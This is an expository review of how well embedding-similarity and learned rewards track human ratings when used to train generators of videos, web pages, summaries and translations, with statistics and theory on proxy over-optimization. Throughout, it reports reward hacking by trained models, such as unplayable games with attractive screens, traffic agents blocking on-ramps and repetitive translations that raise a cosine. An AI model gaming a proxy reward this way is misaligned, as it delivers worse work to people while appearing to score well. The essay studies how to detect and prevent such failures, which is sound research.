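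Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a higher correlation and a good outcome in *EgoForge*. They trained a generator of first-person videos on scores from GPT-5.5, which judged, among other things, how closely the end of each video matched a target image. The total reward had a rho of 0.80 with people's mean ratings. After training, ratings for following the instruction rose from 3.94 to 4.75 out of 5, and the three other reported ratings also rose. When Shen and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the videos in a control run, an automatic measure of video quality was worse than without any such training, so the gains depended on giving each video its own reward.

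However, the 0.80 comes from a human study that included the trained model and several weaker competitors. Some of the agreement may arise because good generators are easy to tell from bad ones, as in a system-level correlation.

### A rho of 0.75 with a reward twice the human mean

*CogEvol* (2026) describes language models that write slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Its reward for web pages combines two vision-language judges that look at screenshots, checks of the layout on smaller screens, and a probe, which is an automated browser that operates the page's controls. A gate sets the reward to zero if the page fails to respond.

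The CogEvol team checked this reward against human ratings of 128 pages. Two models of different sizes had each written eight pages for each of eight prompts. The ratings ranged from 0 to 5 and apparently came from a single rater, who did not see the rewards. Spearman's rho between reward and rating was 0.749, and Pearson's r was 0.675. But with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human rating 0.25.

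GRPO cancels an offset, even one as large as 0.29, if it is the same for all outputs to one prompt. *CogEvol* relies on this property in an experiment that mixes slides and web pages in every training batch. The two rewards have different scales, but the training code never compares a slide's score with a web page's.

An offset does matter if it applies to only some outputs in a group. Suppose humans rate three working pages 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and a broken page 0. If the reward adds 0.29 to the working pages while the gate keeps the broken one at 0, the rewards are 0.49, 0.54, 0.59 and 0.

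| Page | Human rating | Advantage from rating | Reward | Advantage from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, weakest | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Working, middle | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Working, best | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Broken | 0 | −1.65 | 0 | −1.71 |

The offset makes the broken page more of an outlier, which increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. This shrinks the gap between the best and the weakest working page from 0.88 to 0.42, so training would do less to favor better working pages over weaker ones.

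Scores that bunch at the top of the scale cause a similar loss. Under earlier instructions, CogEvol's judge gave the maximum mark for scientific correctness to 91% of the pages from one untrained model. The team rewrote the instructions to describe each grade, and the share fell to 3%. On the 128 rated pages, rho for the full reward rose from 0.711 to 0.749.

An offset also matters when the developer uses the reward as an absolute number. For example, a filter that keeps pages scoring above 0.5 would let through many that the rater scored well below the middle of the scale.

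The correlation of 0.749 is more doubtful than the offset. It pools eight prompts and two models, one weak and one strong, so some of it may come from the difference between the models. Suppose the models' averages differ by two within-model standard deviations on both the reward and the human rating. A correlation of 0.50 within each model would then become 0.75 in the pooled data. GRPO compares one model's responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation would be only 0.50, or less if some of that came from differences between prompts.

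A reward can also correlate highly with human ratings and still have a fault that later ruins training. Rho was 0.741 with the two screenshot judges alone, and adding the layout checks, the probe and the gate raised it by only 0.008. Yet the probe and the gate had already made a large difference when the CogEvol team trained a small model twice from the same checkpoint on the same data. With an earlier reward based only on how pages looked, the model's score for games fell by 12.1 points, because it learned to make unplayable games with attractive opening screens. With the probe and the gate added, the score rose by 5.8 points. The rating study had only eight prompts, so it can have included only a few games, and a reward can misjudge one kind of output badly with little effect on the overall correlation.

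### How far off the figure could be

The usual confidence interval for Pearson's r uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For n independent items, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With an r of 0.50 and 100 items, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.102. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.350 to 0.748, which converts to an interval for r from 0.34 to 0.63.

| Independent items | 95% interval for r = 0.50 |
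|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A sample of 100 items is too small to distinguish a "medium" correlation from a "large" one. Even with 1,000 items, the intervals for the two robot reward models overlap (about 0.51 to 0.59 for Wang and colleagues' model and 0.44 to 0.54 for RoboReward). A paired test could still detect a difference because both models scored the same items, but whether RoboReward's measured correlation falls above or below 0.50 is a matter of chance.

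These intervals assume that the items are independent. Outputs for one prompt share its difficulty and its reference, so an odd reference affects all their cosines. A rule of thumb for clustered samples is to divide the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. *CogEvol* has 16 pages per prompt. With a ρ of 0.2, its 128 pages would be worth about 32 independent ones, and the interval around 0.749 would widen from 0.66–0.82 to about 0.54–0.87.

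A bootstrap over prompts avoids having to guess ρ:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the study. Some prompts will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the outputs of each prompt drawn, with their cosines and ratings.
3. Compute the correlation on this new sample, in the same way as for the original data.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

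Resampling individual outputs rather than prompts would usually make the bootstrap interval too narrow, because it would count 16 outputs for one prompt as 16 independent pieces of evidence. Eight prompts are too few even when resampling by prompt, because every resample is drawn from the same eight.

The within-prompt correlation is noisier than one might expect from the number of ratings. With four outputs per prompt, a single prompt's coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.58 if the true correlation is zero. Averaging over 50 prompts, which takes 200 rated outputs, still leaves a margin of error of about ±0.16. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve the margin. More outputs per prompt would also help, but the cosine probably works better for some prompts than for others, and only more prompts can average out that variation.

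### A few terrible outputs

Pearson's r gives great weight to extreme points. Suppose a study has 48 ordinary outputs, for which cosine similarity and human rating are unrelated, and two broken ones, such as an empty answer and one in the wrong language. If both broken outputs lie five standard deviations below the average of the others on both scores, Pearson's r for all 50 is 0.50. Spearman's rho is only 0.12, because it uses ranks and ignores how far the two broken outputs fall below the rest.

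*Tangled up in BLEU* found that outliers inflated correlations in a 2019 comparison of translation systems. YiSi-2, a metric that compares embeddings of the translation with embeddings of the source text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 English–German systems. When two outlying systems were removed, the correlation was −0.01. For English–Kazakh, removing two of the eleven systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Each data point here is a system's average rather than a single output, but outliers can inflate a correlation across single outputs in the same way.

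Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English–Russian system, and its correlation with human ratings was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. *Tangled up in BLEU* identifies outliers from the human scores alone, because a point where the metric and the raters disagree may be an error by the metric, and removing it would overstate the metric's accuracy. The procedure divides each human score's distance from the median by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and drops scores for which the result exceeds 2.5.

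A developer should compute the correlation with and without broken outputs. Catching them is useful, and early in training it may be most of what the reward does. But once the policy stops producing them, a cosine that can only detect broken outputs no longer helps the policy improve. *CogEvol*'s sample of 128 pages includes a cluster of 18 such outputs. The gate gave them all zero, the rater gave them an average of 0.32 out of 5, and the published correlations include them.

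### The human ceiling and the word count

Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly any score can correlate with them. A correlation of 0.50 is about 79% of the maximum if that limit is 0.63, but only about 54% if it is 0.93.

A developer should also find out whether something trivial does just as well. Length is the obvious candidate, because raters often prefer fuller answers, and a longer answer has more chances to mention what the reference mentions. The check costs nothing once the ratings exist. The developer correlates the word count with the ratings within prompts, then computes the correlation that remains between cosine and rating after allowing for length:

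r(c,h | l) = (r(c,h) − r(c,l) × r(h,l)) / √((1 − r(c,l)²)(1 − r(h,l)²))

Suppose the cosine and answer length each correlate at 0.50 with the human ratings and at 0.80 with each other. After controlling for length, the correlation between the cosine and the ratings is 0.10/0.52, or 0.19. Most of the apparent agreement came from both scores being higher for longer answers, and a policy trained on this cosine may just learn to write more.

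Another useful baseline is the cosine between each output and the reference for a different prompt. This score can reward only general features, such as tone, format and vocabulary. If it ranks the answers to a prompt nearly as well as the cosine with the correct reference does, the reference's content contributes very little to the reward's accuracy.

### What r promises

Suppose the developer samples 16 outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest cosine. If cosine and true quality are jointly normal for that prompt, with correlation r, then outputs whose cosine is p standard deviations above average have a quality that averages r × p standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output's expected quality is 1.77r standard deviations above average, or 0.88 when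 r is 0.50. The multiplier is 1.03 for the best of 4 and 2.34 for the best of 64.

The developer can convert the gain to rating points by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the mean ratings within a prompt. If this standard deviation is 0.6 points on a five-point scale, the expected gain is 0.53 points. The observed correlation doesn't need to be corrected for rater noise here, because the noise lowers r and raises the standard deviation by the same factor.

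A perfect proxy would gain the full 1.77, so r is also the share of the possible improvement that a proxy achieves. The formula somewhat overestimates this share for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, which had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 but achieved 21% of the possible improvement, partly because of tied scores.

The formula has no threshold. A proxy with an r of 0.20 still gains 0.35 standard deviations, and each additional 0.10 in r adds about 0.18. If the relation were this simple, any positive within-prompt correlation would justify some training, and a low one would only slow progress.

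### Where the promise fails

The formula assumes that the relation found in the sample continues at scores the sample hardly contains. Training pushes the policy towards exactly those scores. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much a correlation guarantees without assuming normality. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, the one that training starts from. For any trained policy π that produces only outputs the base policy could also produce, they prove that

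(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

- J(π, R) is the trained policy's average true reward and J(π₀, R) the base policy's. With σ_R, the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, the left side is the true improvement in standard deviations.
- R̃ is the proxy, so the first term in the square brackets is the improvement in the proxy, also in standard deviations. The developer can measure it during training.
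- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. For each output, take the probability under π divided by the probability under π₀, and subtract 1. χ² is the average of this over the trained policy's outputs.
- √(1 − r²) reflects the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. The subtracted term is the most that this part could have contributed to the proxy's rise.

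The definition pools all prompts, but the theorem also holds for a single prompt if r is the correlation within that prompt. For best-of-16 sampling, χ² is 16²/31 − 1, or 7.26, regardless of the proxy's distribution. If the proxy is normally distributed, the bound can be compared with the jointly normal prediction.

| r | Pairs in the right order, if jointly normal | Expected gain, if jointly normal | Guaranteed by the bound |
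|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | +0.53 | −2.68 |
| 0.50 | 67% | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 0.75 | 77% | +1.32 | −0.02 |
| 0.90 | 86% | +1.59 | +0.66 |

With an r of 0.50, the theorem guarantees only that any loss will be at most 1.13 standard deviations. It guarantees an improvement only when r exceeds about 0.76. This is the closest thing to a principled threshold for best-of-16 sampling, but few real rewards would meet it within prompts, and the threshold rises as the policy moves further from its starting point. The bound covers the worst case, in which the proxy's errors fall exactly where its scores are highest, so most rewards should do better than the bound.

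Laidlaw and colleagues also showed that such losses occur in practice. In five tasks, including traffic control, insulin dosing and chatbot training, they confirmed that each proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. When they trained on the proxies without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In the chatbot task, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a penalty on χ² raised it to 16.94 instead. The more usual penalty, on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities), raised it to 16.81.

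"Correlated Proxies" uses the correlation to set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is more practical than using it to pass or fail a reward. The recommended penalty is σ_R̃ × √(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ_R̃ is the standard deviation of the embedding-similarity reward under the starting policy, r is that reward's correlation with human ratings, and χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. A weaker correlation therefore calls for a stronger penalty, but √(1 − r²) changes slowly, from 0.95 at an r of 0.30 to 0.66 at 0.75.

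Even a proxy that is almost perfectly accurate on test data can lead to high regret, meaning the trained policy falls far short of the best achievable true reward. Test error weights each kind of output by how often it occurs in the test set, and training can change those frequencies completely. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a stock answer with a cosine four standard deviations above average and quality two below. A sample of 200 outputs has a 2% chance of containing one, and the stock answers change the true correlation by less than 0.002. A training run with 64 outputs per prompt would produce one about every 156 prompts, and each time the update would make it more likely. A policy that ended up giving only the stock answer would have a χ² of 9,999, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

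Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They write the proxy as true quality plus an error, and find that the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can then produce outputs with errors above t a fraction c/t of the time and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average reward by at least about c, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore become arbitrarily high while the policy hardly changes and its true quality stays the same.

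Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, and a raw cosine cannot exceed 1. The bound still leaves plenty of room for smaller errors. If a prompt's cosines average 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.016, the maximum of 1 is 7.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that true quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. But earlier experiments with learned reward models had found over-optimization anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true quality.

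An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much that dependence can matter. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and is exact for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.52. Outputs that score one standard deviation above average on the proxy have a mean quality of 0.89, better than the 0.52 that the jointly normal formula predicts. At two standard deviations above average, the formula predicts 1.04, but mean quality is only 0.30, because mediocre outputs with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones at the top of the proxy's range. At still higher scores, mean quality rises again towards 1, not towards 0 as they state, because the better of the mediocre outputs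 need smaller errors to reach those scores.

A plot of the average human rating against the cosine can reveal such a bend, which a single coefficient can't. The plot needs enough high-scoring outputs, and in a random sample of 200, only about five would score more than two standard deviations above average, so it should also include the separate sample of top-scoring outputs.

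## News summaries, 2019: embedding cosine checked and rejected

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) checked two embedding cosines against human ratings of news summaries and rejected both as rewards. They wanted to replace ROUGE, a family of scores that count the word sequences a summary shares with a reference. Most summarizers trained by reinforcement learning at the time used ROUGE as their reward. It ranked whole systems fairly well, but the researchers doubted that it could pick out the best of several summaries of one article. They compared twelve automatic scores with human ratings, then used the same ratings to train their own reward.

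### What the raters judged

The ratings came from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), in which crowd workers rated summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four neural models and a reference made up of the highlights that the news site published with the story. Workers scored fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale. Böhm and colleagues coded the scale from −1 to 1 and treated the average overall rating as a summary's true quality.

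They report five raters per summary, which would make 12,500 judgments. Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three raters, and about 10,000 judgments across this task and a second one. The number of raters affects the ceiling on correlation. In their data, the variance between raters equaled the variance in quality, so a single rating had a reliability of 0.50. The ceiling is then 0.91 with five raters and 0.82 with two.

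A bigger problem is that Chaganty and colleagues asked workers to rate language quality and left judging the choice of content for later work. Workers saw the summary, apparently without the article. A well-written summary that missed the main event could get the top rating, even though the omission would probably lower its cosine with the reference.

Chaganty and colleagues also had workers edit the summaries, and compared the amount of editing with their own embedding similarity measure. Of the 1,438 model-written summaries with a similarity above 0.5, 25% needed heavy editing. Of the other 562, 48% did. One summary stated twice that a commission would investigate two firms, and needed heavy editing despite a similarity of 0.72. Another, about the earthquake in Nepal, needed almost no editing but had a similarity of only 0.27. It described details of a rescue at length, such as the boy's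 shirt and neck brace, that the reference leaves out.

### Precision and recall among the best summaries

Böhm and colleagues computed the cosines by embedding each summary and its reference with either BERT or InferSent, an older sentence encoder. Besides correlations, they measured each score's precision and recall in identifying good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Precision is the share of summaries selected by the score that were good, and recall is the share of good summaries that were selected.

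| Score | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| InferSent cosine | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.460 |
| BERT cosine | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Learned reward | 0.505 | 0.531 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

The correlations were probably computed within each article and then averaged. Böhm and colleagues list Kendall's tau on their code page, and it is about 85% of rho, as expected for groups of five. In a large pooled sample, tau would be closer to two thirds of rho.

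BERT cosine had the best precision and recall of the twelve existing scores. But more than half of the summaries it picked were not good, and it missed more than half of the good ones. Böhm and colleagues concluded that training a model on any of the twelve could hardly lead it to write high-quality summaries.

They set the threshold at 0.50, which has no special meaning here. Recall is about 1.1 times precision for every score in the table. This is consistent with using each score to pick two summaries per article, 1,000 in all, with about 910 of the 2,500 summaries being good. Random picks would then have a precision of about 0.36, and perfect picks 0.91. On this scale, BERT cosine is about 14% of the way from random to perfect, ROUGE-1 about 5% and the learned reward about 35%.

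The reference was one of the five summaries, and its cosine with itself is 1. Böhm and colleagues do not mention leaving it out. If they kept it, the reference always ranked first by cosine, and only the second pick tested the measure.

Plain BERT is a poor similarity measure, but a better encoder did not solve the problem. Böhm and colleagues later tried Sentence-BERT on the same ratings and got a rho of 0.309 or 0.289, depending on its training data. MoverScore, which compares texts word by word through their embeddings, reached between 0.323 and 0.331. One version did slightly better when it compared the summary with the article than with the reference, so the reference added nothing to its agreement with the raters. An encoder trained for similarity still measures closeness to the reference, which is not what these raters were judging.

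### A good metric and a good reward

According to Böhm and colleagues, a good evaluation metric ranks summaries correctly at every level of quality, but a good reward mainly has to separate the best from the mediocre and the bad, because training moves the model towards whatever scores highest. The cosines did badly by this standard, since summaries with the highest possible average rating received about the same cosines as lower-rated ones.

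Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, later worked out why errors at the top cost more. They assume that the proxy depends only on an output's true quality, and that under the starting policy both are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Training with a KL penalty of strength β makes an output with proxy score u more likely in proportion to e^(u/β). The average true quality after training is then

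∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β (e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of outputs with proxy score u. If β is 0.1, outputs at the top of the proxy's scale get about 22,000 times the weight of those at the bottom.

Two faulty proxies can have the same correlation with true quality, 0.75, and still give different results in training. In this example, the first ranks the better half of outputs correctly and reverses the order of the worse half, while the second reverses the better half and ranks the worse half correctly. At a β of 0.1, training on the first raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90, the same to two decimals as a perfect proxy would. Training on the second raises it only to 0.60, and weakening the penalty eventually brings it back to 0.50, because the output this proxy scores highest is of median quality. Measuring precision among the top outputs can distinguish the two proxies.

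A real cosine is messier because it gives different scores to equally good outputs. Low precision among the top-scored outputs also doesn't necessarily mean that the metric is unusually weak there. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found that summarization metrics disagree with one another within any narrow range of scores, perhaps because summaries of similar quality are hard to rank. Most of BERT cosine's low precision follows from its low correlation with the ratings. If its scores and the ratings were jointly normal with an r of 0.335, precision would be about 0.48, close to the observed 0.44. The same calculation for the learned reward gives 0.56, which matches the observed value.

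Neither statistic measures how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even an accurate reward trains a model slowly if the model's outputs all receive similar scores, and that the same reward can therefore work well for one model but not another. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should partly offset this problem for cosines.

Böhm and colleagues also expected a metric to work across genres, while a reward could serve a single task. The reverse is often true in current practice. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) describes metrics as the more specialized of the two, because developers now want one reward model to score many kinds of output. A cosine reward for one narrow task is closer to Böhm and colleagues' idea of a reward.

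### A reward learned from the same ratings

The learned reward needs no reference. BERT turns the article and the summary into one vector each, and a small network with a single hidden layer maps the two vectors to a score. Böhm and colleagues left BERT unchanged and trained only the network, using pairs of summaries of the same article. The network's scores rᵢ and rⱼ imply a probability that summary i is the better one:

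P(i better than j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Training raises this probability when people rated summary i higher. Each article has five summaries, which make ten pairs. In each of five rounds, Böhm and colleagues trained on 64% of the data, used 16% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%.

The learned reward reached a rho of 0.505 using the same BERT model that had given 0.312 with cosine. The comparison isn't exact, because the network took the article as input, while the cosine used the reference. Still, BERT's vectors evidently contained information about quality that the cosine didn't capture. PrefBERT, a later scorer for longer answers, also learned from human ratings.

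Some of the improvement may be specific to this data set. The test summaries came from the same four models and news sites as the training summaries, so the network could score well partly by recognizing a weak model's style. Chaganty and colleagues had found that learned metrics often do poorly on systems they were not trained on. Using the reward to train new summarizers was therefore a harder test than the correlation.

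Böhm and colleagues ran that test twice. The first summarizer selected whole sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles on a scale of 1 to 3, along with summaries from two systems trained with ROUGE.

| Sentence-selecting system | Average human rating | Rated best, share of articles | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 2.52 | 70.0% | 39.6 |
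| Refresh, trained on ROUGE | 2.27 | 33.3% | 40.0 |
| ExtAbsRL, trained on ROUGE | 1.66 | 6.7% | 41.5 |

The order by ROUGE is the exact reverse of the order by human rating. ExtAbsRL repeated sentences in four of its 30 summaries, and raters gave those four an average of 1.2.

However, these three systems differ in design as well as reward. The winning system received a bonus of 0.5 for every sentence it took from the first three in the article, which may have helped a good deal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a later OpenAI study by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to the reference summary. The 2.52 therefore reflects the reward, the bonus and the system's design together.

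The second test isolates the reward better. Böhm and colleagues trained ExtAbsRL's sentence selector once with ROUGE and once with the learned reward, and a fixed second network rephrased the selected sentences. Three people rated the resulting summaries for 20 articles, giving an average of 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. The learned reward's summary was rated higher for 15 articles and ROUGE's for three. The sample is small, but a split of 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time if the two rewards were equally good.

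### An untested prediction

Böhm and colleagues found that cosine agreed weakly with the ratings and predicted that it would make a poor reward, but they never trained a summarizer on it. A third run of ExtAbsRL with a cosine reward, plus 60 more ratings, would have tested the prediction.

The correlations alone suggest that cosine would help as a reward, but less than the other reward. Under the jointly normal formula, picking the best of several outputs by cosine, with an r of 0.335, achieves about a third of the possible improvement, while a reward with an r of 0.531 achieves about half. The stronger evidence against cosine is that it stays flat among the top-rated summaries, which may be partly due to the references. If people prefer an article's opening sentences to the reference, a summary better than the reference has to differ from it, and cosine penalizes the difference. What the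 raters judged was also a poor match for what cosine measures. Cosine might have correlated better with ratings of how well each summary covered the article.

By contrast, training results from about the same time favored a related score, BERTScore. Li and colleagues trained summarizers on it, partly with CNN and Daily Mail articles. For 500 of these articles, people compared the BERTScore model's summaries with those of a model trained on ROUGE plus an ordinary supervised objective. They judged the BERTScore model's summary more relevant in 48.7% of cases and less relevant in 38.5%. They found it more fluent in 54.0% and less fluent in 31.7%.

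The baseline was easy to beat, since about two thirds of its five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 22% for the BERTScore model. Li and colleagues' judges also did not compare the BERTScore model with the model it started from, so the result shows an advantage over ROUGE but not whether the training improved the model. Still, the BERTScore model beat the baseline even though MoverScore, a similar metric, had a rho of only about 0.33 on Böhm and colleagues' ratings, so a correlation that low evidently doesn't rule out a usable reward.

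*SUPERT* (2020) checked another embedding score against human ratings, then used it as a reward to train a summarizer. The score compares a summary with important sentences from the source documents, and it agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics that need no reference. But the reported gain of up to 17% was in ROUGE-2, which had the second-lowest rho of the twelve scores Böhm and colleagues tested.

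In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured what happens when summaries are optimized for ROUGE, which Böhm and colleagues had only inferred from correlations. The experiment is now old, and its summarizers had at most 6.7 billion parameters. The team collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained reward models on them. They then had a summarizer write N summaries of each post, kept the one that scored highest under ROUGE or a reward model, and asked people how it compared with the reference. As N grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than the quality of those chosen by the reward models.

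ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs written by the starting models, but on only about 50%, the same as chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. The learned rewards agreed with raters on 62% of those pairs. But when Stiennon and colleagues trained hard against an early version of the learned reward, people liked the summaries less and less, and the reward eventually became negatively correlated with their preferences. As Gehrmann points out, the comparison included no semantic-similarity metrics, so it also left the prediction about cosine untested.

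## Machine translation: a similarity reward that helped and one that collapsed

Machine translation researchers have trained models on an embedding cosine and had people rate the results, an experiment that is missing for news summaries. The average rating rose for three source languages and fell for a fourth. A later team trained models on BLEURT, a learned similarity score that agrees with human ratings much better than word overlap does. One of those models translated more than a third of its test sentences as the same hotel review.

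Both teams used minimum risk training, which is older than GRPO but also compares several outputs for one prompt. It starts from a model that has already learned from human translations. For each source sentence x, the model produces a set U(x) of candidate translations, and training lowers their expected cost, or risk:

Risk(x) = Σᵤ cost(t, u) × p(u | x) / Σᵤ′ p(u′ | x)

Both sums run over the candidates in U(x). The reference translation is t, the model's probability for candidate u is p(u | x), and the cost is 1 minus the reward. Each update shifts probability from candidates whose cost is above the weighted average to those below it. Adding a constant to all the costs for one sentence does not change the update, so the within-prompt correlation matters here as it does for GRPO. Unlike GRPO, minimum risk training does not divide by the standard deviation, so candidates with nearly equal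 scores cause only a small update.

### A cosine that needed a length penalty

In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) built their reward, SimiLe, on a simple encoder that averages one fixed 300-number vector per token. They trained these vectors on 16.8 million paraphrase pairs so that the cosine between two paraphrases would be higher than the cosine with a similar sentence that was not a paraphrase.

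Before training any translation model, they compared the cosine with human ratings of individual translations from two years of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They did the same for BLEU and for METEOR, an overlap score that credits synonyms.

| Score | Spearman's rho, 2015 | Spearman's rho, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 0.582 | 0.531 |
| Cosine with length penalty | 0.584 | 0.532 |
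| BLEU | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| METEOR | 0.589 | 0.572 |

The cosine did slightly better than BLEU and slightly worse than METEOR. Wieting and colleagues attributed METEOR's lead mainly to fluency, which the cosine hardly measures, and expected the supervised part of training to compensate for this. The cosine also ran about 20 times faster than METEOR. They report one correlation coefficient per year, covering seven language pairs in 2015 and five in 2016. They do not mention grouping translations by source sentence, so these may be pooled correlations.

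In their first experiments, nothing prevented a model trained on the cosine alone from writing long sentences, often with repeated words. Because the word vectors are averaged, writing the whole translation twice leaves the average, and therefore the cosine, unchanged. Repetition can even raise the score. Suppose the reference consists of two words with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the output contains both plus a wrong word, (0, 0, 1). The cosine is 0.82. Repeating the two correct words reduces the wrong word's share of the average and raises the cosine to 0.94.

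BLEU has the opposite weakness. It measures what share of the output's word sequences occur in the reference, so an output can score well by leaving out the difficult parts, and BLEU includes a penalty for short outputs to prevent this. Wieting and colleagues first tried reversing that penalty so that it applied only to long outputs, but this favored short ones. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length:

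LP(r, h) = e^(1 − max(|r|, |h|) / min(|r|, |h|))

SimiLe(r, h) = LP(r, h)^0.25 × cos(r, h)

Here |r| and |h| are the lengths of the reference and the output. If the reference has 20 tokens, outputs of 10 and 40 tokens both have an LP of 0.37. Raising this to the power 0.25 gives 0.78, so each output loses 22% of its score. An output of 22 tokens loses only 2.5%. Wieting and colleagues chose the exponent because a weaker penalty worked slightly better in early tests. In the example with three vectors, the penalty lowers the three-word output's score to 0.72 and the repetitive output's score to 0.65, which puts them in the right order.

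The penalty raised the correlation with human ratings by only 0.002 in one year and 0.001 in the other. The rated translations came from ordinary systems, which seldom repeat a sentence, so the check could not reveal a fault in the cosine that was serious enough to spoil training. The same problem occurred with *CogEvol*'s reward for web pages, where the additions that mattered most in training barely changed the reward's correlation with the ratings.

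### Human ratings for four languages

Wieting and colleagues trained models to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. Each training set had between 208,000 and 284,000 sentence pairs, very few by current standards. The researchers then continued training with eight candidate translations per sentence, using either BLEU or SimiLe as the reward. In both cases they kept the ordinary supervised objective at a weight of 0.2 to 0.4, which held the model close to real translations.

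For each language, translators rated the outputs for 200 test sentences from 0 to 5 on how well each output conveyed the information in the reference.

| Source language | Starting model | Trained on BLEU | Trained on SimiLe | Significance of the SimiLe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 | Narrowly missed against BLEU (p = 0.06) |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Better than BLEU |
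| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 | Better than BLEU and the starting model |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 | Worse than BLEU and the starting model |

All the translations were poor. A rating of 1 means the topic is right but the meaning is different. The gains over the starting model were also small, between 0.04 and 0.09 points, and only the Russian one was statistically significant. Much of SimiLe's advantage over BLEU in Czech and German comes from the BLEU-trained models scoring below their starting models.

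The loss in Turkish was larger than any of the gains, but the automatic scores did not show it. On the full test set, the average cosine rose from 0.660 to 0.678, the largest increase for any of the four languages, and BLEU rose from 14.5 to 15.5. This is a small example of over-optimization, and Wieting and colleagues could see it only because they used human ratings after training as well as before it.

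In the Turkish outputs, they found that repetition was a serious problem for the SimiLe model but not for the other two. They suggest that SimiLe may need a minimum initial translation quality, since the Turkish model started with the lowest BLEU. That is plausible, because training can only favor candidates that the model itself writes, and a weak model may write eight bad ones. The evidence is thin, though, as the Czech model started only 2.5 BLEU points higher and did not get worse.

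The length penalty may also be partly responsible, because it limits an output's length but not its repetition. A model can therefore drop one phrase and repeat another without being penalized. For the reference "We are talking about the 21st century: servants", the SimiLe model wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants", which is almost the right length. It received a 1, while the BLEU model's correct sentence received a 4. The starting model had written the same sentence as the SimiLe model and received a 0, which shows how noisy single ratings are.

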